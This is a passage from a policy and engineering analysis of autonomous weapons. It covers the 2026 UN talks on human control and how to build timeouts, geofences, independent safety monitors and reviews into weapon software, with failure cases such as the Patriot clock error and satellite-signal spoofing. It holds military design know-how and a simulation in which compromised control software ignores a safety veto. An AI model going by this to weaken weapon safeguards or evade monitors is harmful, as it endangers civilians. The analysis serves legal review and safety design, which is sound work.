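The group revised this passage, now paragraph 25, in the final report it adopted in September 2026. Before the adoption, the chair put his understanding of it on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record. In his understanding, a weapon counts because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. It still counts if people gave it a set of potential targets or their characteristics. That changes if people have determined a "specific group of targets", which he explained as a grouping that the attacker's own personnel have chosen, such as one formation they have spotted.

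This is close to the Pentagon's idea of a discrete group of targets, and it leaves open when a group stops being the one somebody determined. In the earlier case of the tanks that scatter before a drone swarm arrives, the swarm seems to be outside the characterisation at launch. The swarm falls inside it once the drones look for anything shaped like a tank, because the software is then choosing within a class. A weapon can thus come under the rules in mid-flight because its designation has gone out of date, and the chair's explanation gives no time after which this happens.

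One proposed change to the paragraph would apparently have excluded a weapon only if people had determined both the target and "the moment of engagement". In another United Nations transcript, a delegation objected that what matters is who determines the target, and that once people have done so, they have already made the critical judgement. That is a fair description of the tank in the desert over two minutes but a poor one of the truck, because people may have judged correctly which vehicle to strike and still be wrong about it by the time of the strike.

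### Duration, scope and perimeter in the December text

The December text contains one outright ban that bears on time and area. It prohibits using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances of use. The reference to circumstances is useful because the same munition could be lawful in a desert but banned in a town. But the ban depends on what IHL already requires, so a government that interprets IHL loosely can do the same with the ban.

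The more concrete wording is in a list of measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control:

- **Scale of the operation.** Those responsible must be able to adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.
- **Mission parameters.** The system must not be able to change them significantly without human intervention. A weapon could therefore not extend its own timeout.
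- **Deactivation.** It must be possible to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" it must have a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.
- **Perimeter.** States should limit operation to a "defined perimeter" and restrict use to "military objects", to make harm to civilians less likely.

The "and/or" lets a timer replace a recall function, even when the timer would stop the weapon too late to protect the returned truck. The perimeter measure has a similar gap because it sets no maximum size.

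Under another paragraph, states "must" take the prohibitions and measures into account when they design, develop and use these weapons. A commander would therefore have to consider a time limit, but the text only recommends setting one. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group's 2023 report had already said that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations.

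### What survived until September

The final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists drafts dated 7 July and 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday, but the report is dated Friday because they formally counted the extra hours as part of the last day.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the result as significantly watered down and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a debate in the final session, shows the middle stage of the process, after the chair had suggested new wording for the paragraphs on human control.

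| Provision | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Setting target parameters does not take a weapon out of scope | Kept, with the distinction between a class of targets and a specific group |
| Ban if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | In the July draft as paragraph 32. Türkiye still listed paragraph 32 among the "must" provisions on 4 September |
| Limits on duration and geographical scope | Still in the chair's wording during the final session, and not among the deletions that Human Rights Watch lists |
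| Limit on the number of engagements | Missing from the chair's wording during the final session |
| Restriction of the types of target | The restriction to military objects was gone by July |
| Defined perimeter | Uncertain. The July draft had four measures where the December text had five |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | In the July draft, deleted by the end according to Human Rights Watch |
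| References to design and development | Deleted, according to Human Rights Watch |

The evidence that duration and geographical scope survived is indirect, and anyone relying on the clause should take its wording from the report itself. The perimeter may have disappeared as a separate measure. In August the ICRC asked for the restriction on targets to be restored but did not ask for the perimeter, which would make sense if it thought the clause on geographical scope already covered it.

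Human Rights Watch also reports that the text now refers only to IHL instead of all international law. This may be slightly too strong, because when In den Bosch presented the report a few days later, he spoke of compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", the phrase the United States had suggested. In the earlier debate, Norway had thought this phrase would also cover human rights law as far as it applies in war.

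Removing the predictability requirement makes limits on time and area more important. The July draft, as the ICRC describes it, required a weapon's selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. In den Bosch describes a replacement that requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. If a commander has less assurance about how the software selects targets, the remaining protection is to reduce the number of things it can select, which only a narrow target profile or a tight limit on time and area does.

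If rules cover only use and no longer cover design and development, manufacturers don't have to build an adjustable timeout. A commander whose munition has a fixed search time of 30 minutes can then obey a duty to keep the search shorter only by not using the munition.

### Duties or examples

The dispute that matters most to a commander was whether the measures are duties. In the debate the United Nations transcribed, the ICRC's delegate said that all of them are required for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. The delegate added that the measures set no precise maximum for area or time, and that two of them require only that a user "can" do certain things, not that the user does them.

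A rule that the duration "can" be limited is weaker than it seems. A munition whose timeout the crew can set anywhere from ten seconds to six hours complies even if the crew leaves it at six hours over a town. Bangladesh's delegate objected that wording such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options.

Israel wanted the text to make the measures explicitly optional. Its delegate described the list as practical tools for specific circumstances and proposed that measures "can include, where appropriate, the following". Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations either. Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence as "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan preferred mandatory wording but would accept the chair's version if nobody weakened it. The ambiguity was therefore deliberate, and it probably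 made consensus possible.

The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria wanted the number of engagements restored, as did Portugal, Ireland and Egypt, according to the ICRC. Opponents argued that "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway replied that requiring new authorisation after a certain number of strikes is a very practical way of keeping results in line with what the commander judged before activation.

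Delegates also disagreed about whether one judgement before launch is enough. The chair's wording allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use will comply with the law. Pakistan's delegate pointed out that a commander could satisfy the paragraph by making that determination in good faith, regardless of his ability to constrain the weapon afterwards. In the truck example, a commander would arguably comply with the chair's wording if he judged the strike lawful at 10:00, the soldiers handed the truck back at 10:05, and the weapon struck it at 10:20.

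Ireland and Norway wanted people to remain able to put their judgement into effect, and Norway added that this should include reassessment when circumstances change. Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant control, which is impossible in air defence because threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that people must be able to apply a judgement whenever the law requires one. Under that rule, a gun that shoots down missiles could operate on a judgement made before activation, but a munition that circles over a town for twenty minutes could not. This seems the better rule for a moving target, since it depends on how much can change before impact.

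### The positions of the main parties

Türkiye accepted the report on conditions that its delegate read out on 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate said that provisions with "must" reflect only existing obligations and bind each state only as far as those obligations apply to it. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the main rules on targeting. The delegate also said that references to control and human judgement create no new standard and do not require constant direct control, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one.

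The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the position Russia's delegate gave at a preparatory meeting a few days later. Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, since IHL already applies in full. It described human control as important for compliance but wanted each state to decide on the forms and methods, so Russia would choose the time limits for its own commanders.

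Other delegates' replies suggest that the United States wanted the relevant factors assessed in good faith, using information reasonably available at the time. By Israel's account, it did not regard the measures as a list of requirements. According to Pakistan's delegate, it also proposed that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. That would fit Directive 3000.09, in which the commander's intentions set the limits beforehand.

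In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states at the end of the session, including 70 parties, a majority of the convention's parties. A majority is not enough, because the CCW decides by consensus. At the preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still called the result a solid basis and warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not solve the remaining issues.

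### Two more years

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and closed in the early hours of 21 November. It delivered less than campaigners wanted. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The ICRC had urged states to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027.

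The parties instead gave a group of governmental experts two years to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal nature, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It could be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" after some delegations rejected "negotiate". A majority wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one.

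Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations in October. Stop Killer Robots described the mandate as "watered-down".

Until the group finishes, commanders have to rely on general IHL and their own armed forces' directives, because no treaty sets a time or area limit for autonomous weapons as a class. The rules on mines continue to apply. The 163 states could also try to negotiate outside the CCW, where no single government could block them. The landmine and cluster munition bans were negotiated outside it, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined them. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and a treaty without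 the main producers would not cover many of these weapons.

### Figures in the rule

A drafter in the new group could write numerical limits into the rule, set a general standard, or require each commander to set and record limits.

Suppose a treaty allowed an autonomous weapon to search at most a 1 km square for at most ten minutes. In the desert, the weapon could encounter an average of 0.12 similar vehicles besides the target, close to the 0.1 that earlier sections treated as acceptable. In the town, it could encounter about 125. A limit strict enough for the town, such as a square with 50 m sides for eight seconds, would be useless in the desert, because a vehicle at full speed crosses such a square in under three seconds on average.

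Separate figures for populated and unpopulated areas would help. Additional Protocol I already has a suitable category, the "concentration of civilians". But the land outside towns varies too much for one figure. On farmland with 0.1 similar vehicles per square kilometre, ten minutes over the 1 km square would bring the expected number to 1.2, twelve times the allowance.

Numerical limits have advantages. An engineer can build a timer to them, a commander in a hurry cannot interpret them loosely, and both sides in a war know what the other has promised. The risk is that crews will treat a maximum as an entitlement and set ten minutes for every strike because the treaty allows it. A drafter would have to add that staying under the maximum does not by itself make a strike lawful.

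Fixed figures work better for quantities that depend less on the place, so a limit on the number of engagements belongs in the text. If a weapon may strike only once before a person must authorise it again, it can hit at most one wrong vehicle per authorisation, even in the town. The limit does not make that first hit less likely. But it is simple to build and understand, and it rarely hinders the weapon in the desert, where there is seldom a second vehicle to strike.

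### A standard such as "adequately anticipated"

A standard adapts to the place without anyone having to define categories. In the town, 60 seconds after the last report of a moving vehicle, about 27 other similar vehicles could be within reach. A commander could say that he anticipated a hit on one of the 28, but no reasonable reviewer would call that adequate. In the desert, the expected number of other similar vehicles is 0.03, so the standard is easily met.

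The standard is hard to apply in intermediate cases. After 280 seconds in the desert, the flight and command time of the missile in the earlier section, the expected number of other similar vehicles within reach is 0.56, which gives a 43% chance that there is at least one. Two lawyers applying the standard honestly could disagree about whether the effect is "adequately anticipated". One may accept that it is because the vehicle probably stayed on the road, and another may refuse because nobody knows whether it did. The commander would learn who was right only afterwards, if at all.

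Singapore defended the word "anticipated", arguing that the law requires a forecast, not perfect prediction. That is correct, but a forecast needs data. If commanders need only use the information reasonably available, as the United States proposed, a commander who has no estimate of the traffic may claim that he did his best without one, so the standard would be loosest where commanders know least. Drafters could close this gap with one sentence saying that a commander who cannot estimate how many objects in the area fit the target profile must not activate the weapon there.

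### A duty to set and record limits

A commander could also have a duty to write the limits down before activation, with the reasons for them. The December text requires a responsible chain of command and a human assessment of legal obligations, but no clause requires a record of the time and area chosen. The entries for a moving vehicle that no sensor is following could look like this:

| Entry | Town | Desert |
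|---|---|---|
| Last observation of the vehicle | 10:00:00 | 10:00:00 |
| Similar vehicles per square kilometre, with source | 10, from a traffic count | 0.01, from aerial pictures |
| Number accepted within reach | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weapon must not strike after | 10:00:02 | 10:01:58 |
| Weapon must not strike farther from the reported position than | 56 m | 1,784 m |
| Weapon available | Drone, 60 s away | Drone, 60 s away |
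| Decision | Do not launch without a track | Launch |

The record is useful because it requires the commander to estimate the density of similar vehicles, a step the standard lets him skip. It also exposes bad decisions, since a commander who enters six hours for the town must also enter either an absurdly low density or an acceptable number in the thousands, and an investigator can question either one.

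The record does not prevent that entry, though, and commanders under pressure may copy yesterday's form. Some strikes would also leave too little time to fill it in, since the command step in the missile example lasts only 20 seconds. Staff could prepare the entries for each zone beforehand, so that the crew adds only the time of the last observation. For the truck, the form would need another line for when somebody last saw soldiers using it. None of the texts gives outsiders a right to see such records, so whether they are used would depend mostly on a state's own investigators.

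A duty to record the limits looks like the best core for a treaty, provided that the standard is used to judge whether those limits were good enough. Commanders could still allow two minutes in the desert and none in the town. The treaty would then need figures for only a few things, such as the number of strikes per authorisation, the longest time a weapon may operate without a new human judgement, and how often the mechanism that stops it may fail. The CCW's mines protocol already has that structure, with general duties in the body and figures in a technical annex.

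A mandatory record would probably be easier to agree on than a single maximum for every weapon. Governments that reject new standards of control could still object. Israel, for example, disputed that IHL requires a human determination for each specific use. But a commander who has judged an attack under Article 57 has already considered where and for how long the weapon will act, so it is hard to see why they could not write that down.

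## Setting timeouts and geofences in weapon software

The commander's record for the desert allows no strike after 10:01:58 and none more than 1,784 m from the reported position. Before launch, the crew has to turn these limits into settings in the drone's software. Someone must choose which event starts the timer, what has to stay inside the circle, and what the drone does when it reaches a limit.

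### When the clock starts

Suppose observers last see the vehicle at 10:00:00, the commander designates it at 10:00:20, and the crew launches the drone at 10:00:40. The time limit for the desert is 118 s, and the latest possible strike depends on when the software starts counting.

| Clock starts at | Latest strike | Age of the position by then | Other similar vehicles within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
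| Last sight of the vehicle | 10:01:58 | 118 s | 0.10 |
| Designation | 10:02:18 | 138 s | 0.14 |
| Launch | 10:02:38 | 158 s | 0.18 |

The differences are small because the staff worked fast. If the report had waited ten minutes at a headquarters, a timer that starts at launch would still allow 118 s. When the timer ran out, the position would be about 12 minutes old, and about 3.7 other similar vehicles could be within reach.

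A timeout that counts from launch is the easiest to build. The weapon can detect its own launch and measure the whole interval with one onboard clock, so nobody has to enter a time. Counting from designation ties the limit to the commander's judgement, but the commander may have relied on old information. Only counting from the last sighting measures the true age of the position, but it requires every headquarters and computer that handles the report to pass on the time of observation unchanged.

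A crew can get most of both advantages by setting the timer to the time remaining at launch. In the example, 40 s have already passed, so the timer is set to 78 s and the drone still stops at 10:01:58. The ground station should do the subtraction, since people in a hurry make mistakes.

Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, programmed rules of this kind for a simulated coastal defence against intruding drones. A confirmed threat stays valid for 10 s and a person's authorisation for 15 s. The software sends an interceptor only while both are valid, so a late authorisation cannot make expired evidence valid again. When the software interprets a single sensor reading, it keeps the time of the original observation. But when it combines several readings into a confirmed threat, it stamps the threat with the current time, so camera evidence up to about 2 s old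 is treated as valid for another 10 s. An error of 2 s hardly matters in the desert, but it is most of the town's limit of 2.4 s. The team plans to fix this by passing on the age of the oldest evidence, but postponed the change because it would have altered all their measurements.

The team chose these durations so that readings from different sensors could arrive at different times and still count together. This is a sensible engineering reason, but it has no connection with how long a person's judgement stays true, so a reviewer should ask how the value of any timeout was chosen. The reviewer should also ask whether an authorisation covers only one engagement, because the software in the simulation can send new missions against the same target for as long as the authorisation lasts.

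### What the fence binds

A "keep-in" fence holds an aircraft inside an area, and a "keep-out" fence holds it outside one. Software can store either as a polygon, a rectangle, or a point and a distance from it, according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), which deals with test flights at Edwards Air Force Base. A point and a distance suit the desert example and leave few numbers to get wrong. Keep-out fences could exclude a village inside the circle if someone has entered the village's location in the software.

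The simplest geofence limits the weapon's own position, which the software already calculates for navigation. Civilian drones use this kind of fence. But it limits only where the weapon flies, not what it hits. Suppose a drone armed with a small missile is 1,700 m from the reported position, 84 m inside its fence. Its sensor detects a similar vehicle 300 m farther out, and the drone fires. The missile lands 216 m outside the fence, but the drone never crossed it, so the flight log would record no violation.

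A fence can instead apply to the ground that the sensor sees, so that the software ignores anything outside it and cannot select a vehicle there. The software then has to use the drone's height and tilt, and the terrain, to work out which part of the picture is outside the fence. A vehicle selected inside the fence may still drive out before impact.

Legal reviewers care most about the point of impact, because it determines who gets hurt. To keep that point inside the geofence, the software must predict where the munition will land and keep checking until the weapon can no longer break off the attack. This takes the most calculation, so it leaves the most room for error.

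### The margin inside the fence

A weapon that turns back exactly at the boundary turns back too late. If the fence binds only the weapon's position, the weapon has to start turning some distance inside the boundary:

margin = navigation error + sensor reach + distance covered before the weapon can stop

Suppose the drone knows its position to within 15 m, fires at targets up to 300 m away and flies at 40 m/s. Its software takes one second to react, during which the drone covers 40 m. The drone then turns away in a curve with a radius of about 160 m, so it gets up to 200 m closer to the boundary in total. The margin is 15 + 300 + 200 = 515 m.

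This sum assumes that the drone can still fire while it turns. If the software blocks firing before the turn, the only flight distance that counts is the 40 m flown during the reaction, and the margin falls to 355 m. It falls much further if the software checks the target's position against the boundary. If the drone measures the target's position relative to itself to within 20 m, and the vehicle can drive 30 m during the missile's two-second flight, the margin is 65 m, including the navigation error of 15 m.

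| Rule in the software | Margin | Usable part of the desert circle | Usable part of a 1 km square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone turns back, may fire while turning | 515 m | 51% | None |
| Drone stops firing, then turns back | 355 m | 64% | 8% |
| Software checks the target's position | 65 m | 93% | 76% |

None of these margins fits inside the town's circle, which has a radius of only 56 m. If the fence is meant to protect people on the other side, a reviewer should also add the warhead's reach to the margin, which was 50 m in the earlier example.

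The rule that the target must be inside the boundary has the smallest margin and depends on the most complicated software. If the sensor mismeasures the distance to a target outside the boundary, the software may place the target inside and the drone may fire. A cautious design would therefore also limit the drone's own position, so that a sensor fault cannot cause a strike arbitrarily far outside the boundary.

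A drone's stopping distance changes during flight with its speed and the wind. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes a NASA geofencing system that continuously recalculates this distance, so that a faster drone gets its warning farther from the boundary. To account for wind, NASA's engineers considered assuming the strongest wind in the forecast or forbidding take-off when the wind is too strong. NASA (2020) reports tests that put two drones through an actual flight termination so that engineers could study how wind and the slowing propellers affect the fall.

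Margins grow fastest when they must include time for a person to decide. *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019) allows 20 s for a decision at 128.6 m/s, which gives a buffer of 2,572 m. The drone in the example would cover 800 m in 20 s, more than its margin of 515 m.

### What happens at the limit

A timer may expire during an attack. If the record sets 10:01:58 as the latest time for a strike and the missile flies for two seconds, the software must block firing from 10:01:56. For a slower munition, the launch cutoff is earlier.

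The crew must also decide what becomes of the weapon afterwards.

- **Self-destruction** ends the threat and leaves little for clearance teams, if it works. But the warhead explodes at a place nobody chose as a target. There is little objection to this over empty desert, but over a town it could cause more harm than the strike would have.
- **Return** saves an expensive drone and avoids an explosion. The drone needs fuel for the way back and working navigation, and its crew has to receive a weapon that may still be armed. A missile or shell cannot return.
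- **Disarming** prevents the explosion, though the drone still falls on something and leaves explosives on the ground. For civilian drones, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, regard cutting the motors as an option over an uninhabited field, and suggest a parachute near populated areas.
- **Asking the operator** is the only response that can renew the human judgement. The software needs a rule for silence, because if silence meant permission, jamming the link would lift the limit.

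Civilian engineers combine such responses. In *DesCert* (2022), a drone that breaches its fence may continue its mission if it gets back inside the margin within five seconds. Otherwise it lands, reports its position and ends the mission. A weapon could prompt the operator before the limit, stop firing at the limit, and then fly to a place the crew chose before launch to land or destroy itself.

Software needs a separate setting for a lost control link, and designers make opposite choices. Drones made by DJI, the largest manufacturer of civilian drones, can return home when they lose contact with the controller, which protects bystanders. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes limited autonomy in weapons as a "fail-safe" that lets the mission succeed when jamming interrupts control.

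The better choice depends on when the link fails. If it fails while the drone is closing in on a vehicle it has tracked continuously, finishing the attack carries out a choice that a person made seconds ago. If it fails during a search, the person who was supposed to confirm the target no longer can. A reasonable setting would let the drone finish an attack on the tracked vehicle until the time limit on either the position or the human judgement expires, and would forbid it to select another vehicle.

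If a person has to trigger a limit over the communications link, the limit fails when the link fails. Dill and colleagues cite an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that stopped responding to commands during a test in August 2010 and entered protected airspace around Washington.

### Clock errors and the Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

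After the radar first detects a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and processes only what the radar finds in that region, the "range gate". The prediction uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and then converted the count into a number with a fractional part. It had only 24 bits for the conversion, so it lost a little precision, and the error grew the longer the computer had been running.

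| Hours since start | Error in time | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

After about 20 hours, the radar was looking in the wrong place. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli recordings that showed the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Its programmers corrected the software, and on 21 February the Army warned Patriot units about "very long run times" without saying how many hours were too long. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. Restarting the computer takes 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

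An operating limit of eight hours, with a warning on the screen, would probably have prevented the failure. The warning the Army sent was as vague as a rule that a weapon may search only for an "appropriate" time, and each crew had to guess what it meant. The error came to light because Israeli units used data recorders. American commanders had recorders too, but left them off because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

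The Patriot's clock was an excellent timer, losing only about one second in a million. At that rate, a timeout of 118 s would expire about a ten-thousandth of a second late. The error, which had grown to 0.34 s, caused harm because the software combined it with the speed of a missile, about 2 km per second in GAO's figures. For a vehicle at 15 m/s, the same error amounts to 5 m.

Mismatched clocks are a bigger danger to a timeout. If the observers' clock is five seconds ahead of the drone's, the report looks five seconds fresher than it is. In the desert, the drone may then strike until 123 s after the observation, and the vehicle may have driven 75 m farther. In the town, five seconds is twice the whole limit. Borghoff and colleagues list mismatched clocks among the faults that can silently defeat a system's guarantees. Software can catch some mismatches by refusing to launch when a report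 is timestamped in the future, or when nobody has synchronised the clocks recently.

### A fence in the wrong place

False satellite signals can make a drone calculate its position as 2 km west of where it really is. The stored fence has not changed, but in effect it lies 2 km farther east on the ground. The drone can therefore be outside the intended area while every check passes and its log shows it inside the fence.

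In March 2026, armed drones that Ukraine had sent against Russian Baltic ports went off course and came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours. One struck the chimney of an Estonian power station less than 50 km from the port of Ust-Luga, and another detonated in Latvia. Officials and analysts named Russian jamming and false signals as a likely cause, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). Some targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukraine, a distance over which a one-degree heading error puts a drone about 17 km off course.

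Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that by December, Estonia's defence minister had counted 39 drone entries on 12 days, and six drones had fallen on Estonian territory. Possible causes include human or technical errors in setting the routes. NDTV's *Ukrainian Drones Stray Into Baltic Airspace, Raising Tensions With Russia* reports that Ukraine accuses Russia of steering the drones there on purpose, while a Swedish military source said that Ukraine deliberately flies close to the border, which Ukraine denies. If false signals were the cause, a geofence that relied on the same signals would not have stopped the drones.

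A drone can detect a false position if it has a second, independent way to locate itself. When the two positions differ by more than their normal errors, the software should treat the drone as if it had reached its boundary. Smaller errors can occur without enemy interference. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes a test aircraft that crossed its own geofence several times on one flight, possibly because it misjudged its position.

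Wrong coordinates are harder to detect on board, because the drone will stay precisely within a fence around the wrong place. If someone types 0.21 instead of 0.12 degrees of latitude, the fence moves by 10 km. Young and colleagues consider polygons the most error-prone part of the stored data. They apply the standards that airlines use for navigation data, which require, among other things, that each value be current and traceable to its origin. More simply, weapon software can reject any fence that does not contain the reported target and show the fence on a map to a second person before launch. The target check misses the error if the crew copies one wrong position into both fields, so the second person should work from the observers' report.

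### Who can change the setting

The company that controls a geofence can switch it off, even if it works well. From 2013, DJI built geofencing into its drones to keep them away from airports, prisons and government buildings unless the company unlocked the area for a user. On 13 January 2025, no-fly zones in the United States became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app warns the pilot but no longer prevents the flight, as DJI (2025) announced and DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025) reported. Once users connected the app to the internet and pressed "Update", the same aircraft that had been blocked from taking off in a zone could fly there.

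DJI had serious reasons. In a second statement, it pointed out that regulators had never required geofencing and that the zones did not always match official US data. Pilots who already had official approval still had to wait for a manual review by the company, which was especially awkward for emergency services. DJI called the fence a tool for education, not enforcement.

Commanders could make the same arguments about a weapon. A crew defending a convoy might find that its drone will not fire 40 m beyond a line somebody drew last week, and ask the manufacturer for an update so that crossing the line only triggers a warning. The hardware would not change, but a legal review from before the update would no longer describe how the weapon behaves. The reviewer should find out which limits the crew can change, which only the manufacturer can change, and whether a change triggers a new review.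 A workable arrangement would let the crew tighten a limit freely but loosen it only up to a ceiling that needs higher approval. Convincing outsiders that the ceiling is really installed is a harder problem.

### Monitors that run apart from the main software

Geofences on commercial drones usually share the autopilot's processor and sensors. Dill and colleagues point out that the fence then fails when the autopilot does. NASA's Safeguard is a separate device with its own positioning system, its own software, and only a few simple functions that engineers can test thoroughly.

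Safeguard calculates three boundaries. The "hard" boundary is the limit itself. The "terminate" boundary is inside it by the greatest distance the drone could travel after losing power. The "warning" boundary is still farther in, and when the drone reaches it, Safeguard signals the autopilot to turn away. At the terminate boundary, Safeguard activates a separate mechanism that can cut the motors, open a parachute or force a landing, whatever the autopilot is doing.

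In one test, a drone flew along a road at 8 m/s towards a forbidden junction, and the warning made it turn back three times. In another, the engineers simulated an autopilot that ignored the warning, and Safeguard forced the drone to land before it reached the junction. A further series of tests over a simple rectangle produced no false alarms and no missed boundaries. None of the tests included an attempt to deceive the system, but those near buildings included poor satellite reception.

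ASTM's industry standard *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), or F3269, describes the same structure more generally. It covers aircraft with software that is too complex to certify in the usual way, such as a neural network. A simple monitor watches the aircraft, and when the aircraft gets too close to its bounds, a switch hands control to a "recovery function" that keeps it safe. The recovery function can be a person, such as the onboard pilot who takes back control in test aircraft at Edwards. Any violation of the bounds counts as a failure of the monitoring system, whatever the complex software did.

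In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues list the duration and area of an operation among the limits that such a monitor can enforce. This suits weapons well, because a reviewer can trust a timer that blocks firing without understanding how a neural network recognises vehicles. The monitor must be as reliable as the function it restrains, and designers must rule out any operation for which no monitor or recovery function exists. A missile that nobody can divert has neither during its flight, so the monitor must act before the missile leaves the drone.

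Borghoff and colleagues simulated vehicles whose safety monitor could veto commands, and tested how much it helps to enforce the veto independently of the control software. At first, the control software received the veto and was supposed to obey it. When the team simulated a compromised version of that software, the veto prevented none of the collisions. They then put a separate gate between the control software and the autopilot. The gate passed on only the commands that the monitor had approved, and it prevented all the collisions. On a weapon, the equivalent gate would be between the targeting software and the trigger.

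Making the monitor independent does not help if it receives the wrong data. It will enforce a misplaced polygon, and if it shares the drone's satellite receiver, it will share the receiver's errors. But its interventions can help detect other faults, and the 2017 edition of the ASTM standard suggested treating repeated interventions in one mission as a possible sign that the main software is not working properly. A drone that runs into its fence three times in a flight should therefore not get a wider fence until someone has found out why.

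## Checking that the limits are in force

A state that checks its own weapon before fielding it mostly has engineering and legal work to do. An air force that buys a drone with a 60-second timeout, for example, can read the software, run the timer thousands of times and question the manufacturer. When other states check the weapon under an agreement, the result depends on how much access the owner gives them. Without access, a rival government can only look at the drone, which looks the same whether the timeout is 60 seconds or six hours.

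### What a state can establish about its own weapon

Timeouts are easy to test because engineers can run the timer on a bench. If 3,000 runs produce no failure, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 would fail under the conditions they tested. Other conditions may still cause failures. One-hour tests would hardly have revealed the clock error in the Patriot battery at Dhahran, which built up over days. Testers therefore have to vary how long the computer has been running, how old the target report is and when the link fails. Geofences are harder to test because each flight covers only one combination of wind, speed and satellite reception.

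A formal proof covers every combination at once, but engineers can usually manage one only for simple software. Suppose a small program, separate from the software that recognises targets, controls whether a firing command reaches the trigger. Engineers would have to prove four statements about it:

1. At launch, the time remaining is no greater than the approved maximum.
2. The time remaining falls by one second for every second that passes.
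3. No command can increase the time remaining.
4. A firing command reaches the trigger only while the time remaining is above zero.

If all four statements are true, the weapon cannot fire after the maximum time, whatever its recognition software does. The second statement assumes an accurate clock, and a proof that treated the Patriot's clock as exact would have missed the fault. The fourth assumes that no other connection leads to the trigger.

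A proof that a drone stays inside a geofence needs more assumptions, such as that the drone knows its position to within 15 m and that the wind is below a stated speed. If false satellite signals shift its position estimate by 2 km, the proof no longer applies.

No comparable proof exists for software that recognises vehicles. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing on AI that supports targeting decisions, describes formal methods as hard to apply to AI, especially probabilistic systems. Militaries therefore rely on simulations and trials, which give only a partial picture, and data from one war may be a poor guide to another. This is another reason to use a separate monitor such as NASA's Safeguard.

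The third check is the legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded delegates in Geneva of this duty in March. Reviewers can establish who can change the settings, and they can attach conditions, such as a maximum of two minutes and no use in towns, but they cannot know which settings a commander will later enter.

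Reviews must also cover updates to a weapon. The December 2025 version of the rolling text recommends a new review after changes with a "significant impact" on how a weapon selects targets or on its expected effects. Raising a drone's maximum search time from one minute to one hour changes a single number but lets the drone search up to 60 times as much ground. Reviewers should therefore judge a change by its effects, even if it alters little code.

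Weapon reviews are expensive, and Boulanin, in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, sees the cost of testing as a strong incentive for states to share information and good practice. Smaller states have the most to gain, particularly if they import their weapons. A buyer without the source code or the test data is hardly better placed to check the limits than a foreign inspector. It can ask for both in the contract. UNODA lists a March 2026 briefing in Geneva by SIPRI researchers, who treat procurement as the stage at which states settle such requirements.

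### Why outsiders cannot see the limit

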